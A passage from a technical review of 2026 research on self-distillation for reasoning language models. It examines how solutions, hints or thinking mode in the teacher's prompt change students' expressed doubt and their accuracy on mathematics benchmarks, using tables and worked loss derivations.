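Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written without a solution in the prompt, and separately on 800 written with one. The figures are percentages of correct answers when the test prompt contained no solution. AMC 2023 is easier than AIME.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
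| 800 unguided responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| 800 solution-guided responses | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Only the unguided set comes from p(r | x, y), the distribution that rationalization is supposed to imitate. The results show how much this difference can matter, even though both sets would pass STaR's filter, which checks only final answers.

Rationalization had slightly improved GPT-J in the original STaR experiments. GPT-J wrote short rationales and probably didn't check its work to begin with, so it had no such behavior to lose, whereas the DeepSeek model depended on checking its work.

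However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty. The unguided responses averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000, so the second model also learned to write less. Leaving out calculations could lower accuracy even if the tone stayed the same.

### How the student picks up unwarranted confidence

Kim and colleagues propose that the student copies the style of a writer who already has the answer. Such a writer has little reason to consider alternatives or check a doubtful step. The student has no solution to rely on, so when it writes with the same confidence, it commits to its first idea and misses its mistakes.

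In SDPO and OPSD, the teacher never generates a response, but its probabilities reflect the same preference. Kim and colleagues measured the KL divergence between student and teacher at each token. It averaged 0.076 over common tokens, but was 0.516 at one form of "Hmm" and 0.285 at one form of "wait". The two copies' predictions therefore differed much more than usual where the student began to question its work.

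*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in another model, Qwen3-4B. A solution in the prompt lowered the probability of words such as "Wait" and "Maybe" and raised that of words such as "Given" and "holds". Self-distillation then makes words like "Wait" rarer and words like "Given" more common.

Losing a word like "Wait" can matter because written doubt prompts a model to check its work. Kim, Luo and colleagues argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) that many failed solutions drift away from the right answer without an obvious contradiction, so nothing else prompts a check. They cut off failed attempts by two base models at various points, added a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the models continue. About 15%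 of the failed attempts then reached the correct answer, although the added sentence did not identify any mistake. When they kept 90% of an attempt and added nothing, almost none recovered.

Most such doubts are false alarms. Across four reasoning models, an average of only 24% of the corrections that began with unprompted doubt followed an actual error. This helps reconcile the two views of "Wait", since the word can be filler most of the time and still be worth keeping on hard problems, where an unnoticed error ruins the answer.

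### Self-distillation on mathematics problems

SDPO had much the same effect as fine-tuning on guided responses. With complete solutions in the teacher's prompt, it cut the DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score by about 40% and its AMC 2023 score by about 15%. GRPO raised the AIME score from 54.7% to 56.0% and the AMC score from 89.3% to 91.1%. Giving the SDPO teacher only the final write-up made the drops smaller, but the model still did worse than before training.

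A problem from AIME 2024 shows this kind of mistake. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two row numbers add up to 999 and the three column numbers add up to 99. This requires the digits in each column to add up to 9 and the digits in the top row to add up to 8. The model trained with GRPO used both conditions, checked several grids and correctly answered 45. The model trained with SDPO also found both conditions, but used only the first and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It checked its result only against the example in the question, which was certain to satisfy both conditions. Checking a top row of zeros would have exposed the error, because the column numbers would then add up to 27 instead of 99.

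The loss was smaller in Qwen3-8B with thinking on, about 12% on AIME 2024, and larger in Qwen3-1.7B, about 46%. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B seldom expressed uncertainty to begin with, and its AIME 2024 score fell only from 25% to 23%. Its AMC 2023 score rose from 67% to 73%, whereas GRPO raised that score by about 36 points.

Training also changed how certain the model was of its next token. Kim and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token. SDPO made the DeepSeek model less accurate but lowered its average entropy from 0.378 to 0.248. GRPO raised entropy to 0.401.

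### Testing whether lost doubt causes the damage

A drop in uncertainty words could be a side effect of whatever lowers accuracy. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO, without any solution in the prompt, and penalized the ten uncertainty words. Whenever the model wrote one, they replaced that token's advantage A with min(A, −0.5), which made the word less probable even when the response was correct. The model's responses became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO.

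This is the best evidence that suppressing doubt can itself do harm, because nothing else about the training changed. The smaller effect could mean that models also express doubt in other words, or that SDPO does damage in other ways. The penalty may have hurt simply because it punished parts of correct responses. A run that penalized ten equally common but neutral words would show how much of the drop came from that.

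Asking the teacher to sound less certain did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues added an instruction to solve the question from scratch and express as much uncertainty as possible. This raised the number of uncertainty words in the model's responses from 8.8 to 31.4, far below the 182.5 it used without a solution. Using the prompt for the teacher in SDPO helped slightly, but accuracy still fell substantially.

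Letting the teacher's weights follow the student's made matters worse, probably because the teacher then becomes more confident as the student does. Hübotter and colleagues had found that a slowly updated teacher worked slightly better than a fixed one, but they tested this on coding problems.

Shen and colleagues added a self-distillation term to GRPO and trained five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics. Every model scored lower than with GRPO alone when the term had its usual sign, and 2.1 to 11.5 points higher when the sign was reversed so that the student moved away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% on five tests with GRPO alone, 30.6% with the usual term and 65.7% with the reversed one. If the teacher's preferences mainly marked correct steps, moving away from them should have lowered accuracy. However, the method also includes safeguards, such as switching the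 term off when the teacher becomes too certain, so reversing the sign was not the only change.

### Chemistry and the range of problems

Kim and colleagues attribute the success in chemistry to how closely the test resembled the training. The 2,400 chemistry questions cover only six types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and 90% of them were used for training and the rest for testing. The mathematics set had about 14,000 different problems, and the tests came from separate contests. A model can answer directly when it has practised a question type many times, but reconsidering is more useful when the problem is unfamiliar.

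They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO on the training problems too. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which tested the model on other problems, GRPO did better the more problems it trained on. SDPO lowered scores most when trained on the fewest problems, and remained below the original model even with the full set.

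Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, later tested how training on chemistry affected scores in other areas. Their Qwen3-8B scored 77.7% on chemistry after SDPO and 68.9% after GRPO, confirming SDPO's original advantage. But the SDPO model's average score on biology, physics, materials science and tool use fell by 16.6 points, while the GRPO model's rose by 1.6. In physics, SDPO lowered the score from 59.2% to 46.6%.

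The original coding results had a similar weakness, because SDPO trained and tested on the same 131 problems, with some of the automatic tests held back. When Adhinarta and colleagues kept half the problems out of training, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on that half by 3.7 points and SDPO lowered it by 2.5.

### Why OPSD could still improve mathematics

OPSD also puts a complete solution in the teacher's prompt, yet Zhao and colleagues reported gains in mathematics. This may be because thinking mode was off for their student and on for their teacher, so the teacher could encourage exploration even though the solution discouraged it. Kim and colleagues repeated this arrangement with Qwen3-1.7B. Responses grew longer and accuracy improved at first, but the gains faded as training continued. When thinking mode was on for both student and teacher, accuracy declined throughout.

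Two papers from July 2026 are consistent with the second result. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, with thinking on for both copies, OPSD lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 38.1% to 33.9% and its use of uncertainty words from 10.3 to 7.9 per 1,000 tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* reports that OPSD with complete solutions worsened five thinking models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families. It attributes this to the loss of "forking positions", where a model's reasoning could go in more than one direction.

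The gains that Zhao and colleagues reported may therefore come more from the teacher's thinking mode than from the solution in its prompt. Later experiments tested this by removing the solution or replacing it with one for a different problem.

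## What the solution in the teacher's prompt adds, August to November 2026

The first OPSD experiments compared the trained model with the untrained one and with models trained in other ways. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the solution from that of the teacher's thinking mode. The experiments lacked a control with the same training but no solution in the teacher's prompt, or a solution to a different problem.

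Six papers from August to November 2026 include controls of this kind. Leaving the solution out of the teacher's prompt is a useful test mainly when the teacher and student still differ in some other way. If they have the same weights, prompt and thinking mode, they assign the same probabilities to every token, so the KL divergence between them is zero and provides no training signal.

### One answer in six forms

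*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) introduces AMPLE-MATH, a set of 5,319 mathematics problems, each with six versions of the reference text for the teacher's prompt. All six give the same correct answer. One contains only the answer, and each of the others adds a short statement of the method, a list of key points, a polished solution, a narrative summary, or the full reasoning trace with its hesitations and checks. The average length ranges from 13 tokens for the answer alone to 4,916 for the full trace.

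They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,536 of the problems. As in the original method, the student wrote short attempts with thinking off, and the teacher scored them with thinking on. They tested the student with thinking on. The table shows gains over the untrained model, which scored 80.2% on 384 held-out problems and 36.8% on 90 problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the Harvard–MIT tournament.

| Reference in the teacher's prompt | Gain on held-out problems, step 100 | Gain on competition problems, step 50 |
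|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Correct answer | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Statement of the method | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Key points | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Polished solution | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Summary | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Full trace | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Training with the best reference gained 3.1 points, and training without a reference gained 1.8. On the competition problems, training without a reference did better than training with four of the six references. Longer references did not consistently help more.

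Training with the polished solution scored 1.30 points higher on the held-out problems than the control, which was trained without a reference (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41). But Zhang and colleagues compared six references with the control, and six independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about one time in four. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference is not statistically significant.

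The content of the reference still mattered somewhat. When the polished solution or the key points came from another problem, accuracy was about two points lower than with the right ones, and no better than with no reference. Each comparison is based on a single training run.

The reference contributed more in SmolLM3-3B, an open model from Hugging Face. After 50 steps, training with full traces had raised its accuracy by 2.6 points and training without a reference by 0.6, over three runs each. By step 100, both versions had fallen below the untrained model, though the one trained with full traces had lost less. The ranking at step 50 reversed when the model was tested with thinking off, where full traces had added 2.6 points and training without a reference had added 13.2.

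### What a thinking-mode teacher passes on

Suppose the student, with thinking off, writes a doubtful step and moves on. The teacher, with thinking on, might give "Wait" a higher probability at that point, even without a solution in its prompt. Raising the student's probability for "Wait" changes weights that both modes share. The model becomes more likely to check its work, which it could already do in thinking mode, but it learns no new mathematics.

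Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by turning thinking on or off separately for the student and teacher copies of each model. With thinking off for the student and on for the teacher, three Qwen3 models improved from an average of 53.5% to 56.2% on four sets of competition problems, tested with thinking on. Without a solution in the teacher's prompt, they reached 55.4%, a gain of 1.9 points instead of 2.7. When the teacher had thinking off and the student had it on, the average fell to 36.6%.

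The gains were also concentrated on problems that the model already had some ability to solve. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, they were largest on problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all four attempts with thinking off, but the untrained model got 62% of its attempts at these problems right with thinking on. When the researchers repeated OPSD with its original training data, accuracy rose by 10.0 points on 49 competition problems that the untrained model sometimes solved, and by 0.6 points on 27 that it never solved in 12 attempts.

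Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested their models with thinking off, where gains look much larger. Training Qwen3-8B with a thinking-mode teacher whose prompt contained no solution raised its average on the same three competitions from 19.3% to 50.5%. But the untrained model scored 62.5% with thinking on, and training added about two points in that mode, whether or not the teacher's prompt contained a solution.

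### Why long attempts turned gains into losses

Zhang and colleagues then let the student think during training as well, so it wrote attempts of up to about 20,000 tokens. The problems, references and test stayed the same. At step 50, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 83.6% after training on short attempts, about three points above its score before training, and 76.0% after training on long ones, about four points below it. With full traces as references, SmolLM3-3B scored 84.8% after training on short attempts and 78.0% after training on long ones, compared with 82.2% before training.

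Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, found the same pattern on AIME 2024. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 49.9% to 55.4% when only the teacher had thinking turned on, but scored 49.2% when both copies had it on.

When both copies of the model have thinking on, the teacher has no better mode to pass on, and the copies initially differ only in the solution in the teacher's prompt. Kim and colleagues had found that a solution makes a model less likely to express doubt about its work. This is probably part of the explanation, but Zhang and colleagues found that the references also lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "check" in short attempts, where training helped. Leaving these words out of the loss for short attempts hardly changed how often the model used them.

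Another measurement did distinguish the two cases. For problems with both correct and incorrect attempts, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much the reference changed the average log probability of each attempt's tokens. The full trace favoured correct attempts over incorrect ones when attempts were short, but favoured incorrect ones when they were long, so its feedback on long attempts was in the wrong direction on average.

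These measurements come from the untrained model, so they suggest a cause but don't establish it. The loss also covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which is all of a short response but only the start of a long one. Extending it to 4,096 tokens, or spreading it over four parts of the response, made no clear difference at the same training step.

### Moving away from the informed teacher

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, turned thinking off for the student, the teacher and the test. The student and teacher, two copies of the same model, therefore differed at the start only in that the teacher's prompt included the solution. They trained three Qwen3 models for 100 steps and tested them on AIME 2024.

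With a plain KL loss, the student became more like the teacher, as intended, but less accurate. In the smallest model, the divergence fell from about 0.064 to 0.045, responses shortened from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and accuracy fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. He and colleagues then capped each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss at 10⁻⁷. With this cap, the divergence grew during training, and responses became longer and more accurate. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

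A two-token example shows how a cap can reverse the training. Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.3 and "Therefore" 0.7, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss has two terms:

0.9 ln(0.9 / p("Therefore")) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / p("Wait")).

The first term is about 0.23, far above the cap, so the cap replaces it with a constant that doesn't depend on the student's probability for "Therefore". The second term is negative, so the cap doesn't change it, and it becomes more negative as the student's probability for "Wait" rises. So the update raises that probability, although the teacher assigns "Wait" a lower probability than the student does.

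He and colleagues prove that the capped loss has the same gradient as a plain KL loss with a different target. Let p and q be the student's and teacher's probabilities for a token, and let Q be the teacher's total probability on the capped tokens. This target is Q·p for a capped token and q + Q·p for any other token. In the example, the target is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for "Therefore" and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 for "Wait".

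Their own method, Teacher Reversal Alignment (TRA), moves the student away from the teacher deliberately. Ordinary distillation adds log q − log p to the student's log probabilities, which brings them to log q. TRA subtracts the same difference:

log p − (log q − log p) = 2 log p − log q.

The target is therefore proportional to p²/q. For "Wait", p²/q is 0.3²/0.1 = 0.90, and for "Therefore" it is 0.7²/0.9 = 0.54. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, so the target for "Wait" is about twice its original probability. A weaker version, proportional to p^1.1/q^0.1, gives "Wait" only 0.33.

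| Model | Untrained | OPSD with a cap of 10⁻⁷ | TRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4 | 18.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 27.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.1 | 48.5 | 73.8 |

He and colleagues also put solutions to other, randomly chosen problems in the teacher's prompt. With the full-strength version of TRA, the three models then scored 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.2%, 55.8% and 62.9% with solutions to the right problems. These scores are from each method's best checkpoint. Where both kinds of solution clearly changed the probability the teacher gave a token, they changed it in the same direction more than 91% of the time.

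He and colleagues conclude that a solution in the teacher's prompt acts as a "thinking switch" rather than a source of knowledge. Longer responses alone don't explain the gains. When they gave the teacher only a final answer that matched the student's own, TRA lengthened the smallest model's responses from 3,900 to 32,700 tokens, but its accuracy never exceeded 16.3%. The matching answer mainly made the teacher more likely to stop, so moving away from the teacher taught the model to keep writing. In the full-strength version with correct solutions, every response hit the length limit by step 60 and accuracy was zero.

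AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and each model had one training run. Gains of 27 to 47 points are still too large to be due to chance. With the same checkpoints, Qwen3-8B's average over seven tests, including science and logic, rose from 49.7% to 76.4%. The advantage of irrelevant solutions is less certain because it amounts to fewer than three problems per model.

The restriction to thinking-off mode matters more. With thinking on, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 74.7% on AIME 2024 in Shrestha and Tessier's tests, and untrained Qwen3-1.7B scored 49.9% in Ichihara and colleagues' tests. TRA brought the larger model close to its thinking-mode score and left the smaller one below it. The results are good evidence that training can bring out an existing ability, but they don't show that it improved on what the models could already do.

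### How the size of the cap changes the direction

Zhang and colleagues used a cap of 0.05, which is 500,000 times as large. The table applies the formulas above to the two-token example, first with the original teacher and then with one that nearly agrees with the student. The student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.30 in both cases.

| Loss | Target for "Wait" when the teacher gives it 0.10 | Target for "Wait" when the teacher gives it 0.28 |
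|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Cap of 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Cap of 10⁻⁷ | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| TRA, full strength | 0.62 | 0.32 |

With a cap of 0.05, the student moves away from the teacher at tokens where they disagree strongly and towards it where they disagree slightly. With a cap of 10⁻⁷, the student moves away at almost all tokens where they disagree, and the updates are large even when the two copies nearly agree. The claim that OPSD works by driving the student away from its teacher is therefore well supported for tiny caps, but it does not necessarily apply to the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

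Moving a student away from a teacher is also an odd way to test whether the teacher has knowledge to pass on. In the earlier derivative example, the student gave the correct plus sign a probability of 0.6 and the informed teacher gave it 0.95, so its p²/q target is only 0.11. TRA would push the student away from the correct step as well as from the teacher's overconfident style. An unrelated solution in the teacher's prompt produces much the same style but contains no correct steps for this problem, which may be why it did better.

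The plain KL result is a fairer test of whether the student learns from the solution, and there the solution's harm outweighed any benefit. He et al. found less harm with a stronger teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Distillation from this model raised Qwen3-1.7B's average over seven tests from 35.6% to 53.6% without the solution in the teacher's prompt, and to 51.2% with it.

### Correct, unrelated and absent solutions

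Ichihara and colleagues, and Shrestha and Tessier, also left out the correct solution or replaced it with one for another problem. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament. The student had thinking off in training in every row, and in the test in every row except the first.

| Tested by | Model | Teacher's thinking mode | Cap | Untrained | No solution | Correct solution | Another problem's solution |
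|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | On | 0.05 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| Ichihara and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Off | 10⁻⁶ | 18.7 | 0.8 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| Ichihara and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Off | 10⁻⁷ | 20.4 | not tested | 31.1 | 41.4 |
| Shrestha and Tessier | Qwen3-1.7B | On | 0.06 | 9.7 | 16.3 | 22.6 | not tested |
| Shrestha and Tessier | Qwen3-4B | On | 0.06 | 18.9 | 34.6 | 46.4 | not tested |
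| Shrestha and Tessier | Qwen3-8B | On | 0.06 | 19.3 | 50.5 | 49.9 | not tested |
| Shrestha and Tessier | Qwen3-1.7B | Off | 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 | not tested | 10.1 | 19.9 |
| Shrestha and Tessier | Qwen3-4B | Off | 10⁻⁷ | 18.9 | not tested | 22.2 | 31.9 |
| Shrestha and Tessier | Qwen3-8B | Off | 10⁻⁷ | 19.3 | not tested | 48.8 | 58.6 |

In all five rows where the teacher had thinking off and the cap was tiny, putting another problem's solution in the teacher's prompt led to scores 3 to 10 points higher than putting in the correct one. One would expect this if the student was moving away from the teacher. In the last three rows, only the trained models had a penalty on repeated words at test time, so their gains over the untrained models are less reliable than the comparison between solutions.

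Qwen3-4B's collapse to under 1% when the teacher's prompt had no solution also fits this account. The two copies, teacher and student, began with identical probabilities. Once the student drifted slightly, a cap of 10⁻⁶ would have pushed it further from the teacher instead of pulling it back, and nothing in the teacher's prompt would have given the drift a useful direction.

Whether training helps depends on the text in the teacher's prompt. Ichihara and colleagues used one algebra problem as the teacher's example throughout training, and Qwen3-4B scored 35.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 23.2% untrained. When they introduced an error that made the example's final answer wrong, the model still scored 36.0%, much as invalid rationales had reduced the performance of few-shot prompts relatively little in 2022. But physics solutions lowered the score to 18.7%, and the worked example "1 + 1" lowered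 it to 5.2%. The "1 + 1" model's responses were about three times as long as those of the model trained with the algebra example, another case in which longer responses did not reflect better reasoning.

The correct solution sometimes helped a great deal when the teacher had thinking on and the cap was larger. In the tests by Shrestha and Tessier, it added about 12 points to the 4-billion-parameter model and 6 to the smallest, compared with training without a solution. These gains are the clearest evidence that the solution can help. The benefit disappeared in the largest model. When the researchers trained on science problems instead, the 4-billion-parameter model did no better with the solution, and the smallest did better without it on all three science tests.

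Shrestha and Tessier tried to trace what the student had absorbed. With T and N for the teacher's probabilities with and without the solution, and S for the student's, they split the difference between teacher and student into two parts:

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S).

The first part comes from the solution and the second from thinking mode. When the teacher used thinking mode, the student's predictions changed in a way that resembled the second part more than the first. However, comparisons built from other problems reproduced much of both resemblances. Extra resemblance to the correct solution's effect also did not predict a benefit. It was greatest in the smallest model trained on science, where including the solution did harm.

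Ichihara and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on and found little or no benefit from the solution. The test mode may explain part of the difference from Shrestha and Tessier's results, since a model that is already thinking has less to gain. But when Zhang and colleagues tested with thinking off, the model trained without a reference beat the one trained with full traces by 10.8 points, the opposite of what Shrestha and Tessier found with ordinary worked solutions. The two studies also used different problems and training lengths, and no experiment has yet shown which difference matters.

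Li, Xue and colleagues used the same mode for both copies to avoid the effect of mode. When models trained on attempts of up to 256 tokens, correct solutions raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points across five models, and unrelated solutions lowered it by 0.7. With attempts of up to 1,024 tokens, both lowered it by about one point. In a separate test, they gave Qwen3-1.7B's teacher only final answers. The student scored 34.0% before training, 39.9% after training with correct answers, and 40.8% to 42.2% after training with wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which started at 63.5%, got worse with every kind of answer.

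### Full solutions compared with structured guidance

A solution may also contain the right information in a form that the student can't use. In *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the solution with a structured outline. It lists what the problem gives, what would count as solving it and which constraints apply, then a sequence of steps. Each step records the operation, the conditions for using it, what it changes and the resulting state. The outline leaves out the final answer. The student's attempts and the loss stay the same as in OPSD.

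| Model | Untrained | Full solution | Structured outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.7 | 41.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.8 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3 | 63.6 | 65.4 |

The scores are averages over the same three competitions and three training runs. The outline scored about two points higher at every model size. For the smallest model, the difference is no larger than the variation between runs, but for the other two it is several times the variation in the outline's scores. Control runs indicated that the outline helped only if it concerned the right problem and its steps followed from one another, which suggests the student was learning something from the content.

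The researchers chose the best checkpoint separately for each test, which inflates every method's scores. A much larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote the outlines, so some of the benefit may come from its rewriting rather than from the structure.

Shrestha and Tessier obtained the opposite result with a different kind of guidance. They had Qwen3-32B write three to five short hints about the method for each problem. Qwen3-8B scored 31.1% on AIME 2024 after training with these hints in the teacher's prompt. It scored 61.1% when the prompt contained full solutions instead, 66.7% with only the answer, and 69.4% with a full reasoning trace that Qwen3-8B had written itself.

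The teacher in that experiment had thinking off and the cap was 10⁻⁷, so the student was probably moving away from the teacher. If so, a reference helps when it gives the teacher habits that the student should avoid, and brief hints may not do that as well as a complete solution. The low score is therefore weak evidence that hints are a poor way to teach.

AMPLE-MATH offers a fairer comparison because it uses a thinking-mode teacher and the larger cap. The gain was 2.8 points with the key points, 3.1 with the polished solution and 2.4 with the full trace, differences small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for structured guidance comes mainly from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, whose main comparison does not include a run without a reference.
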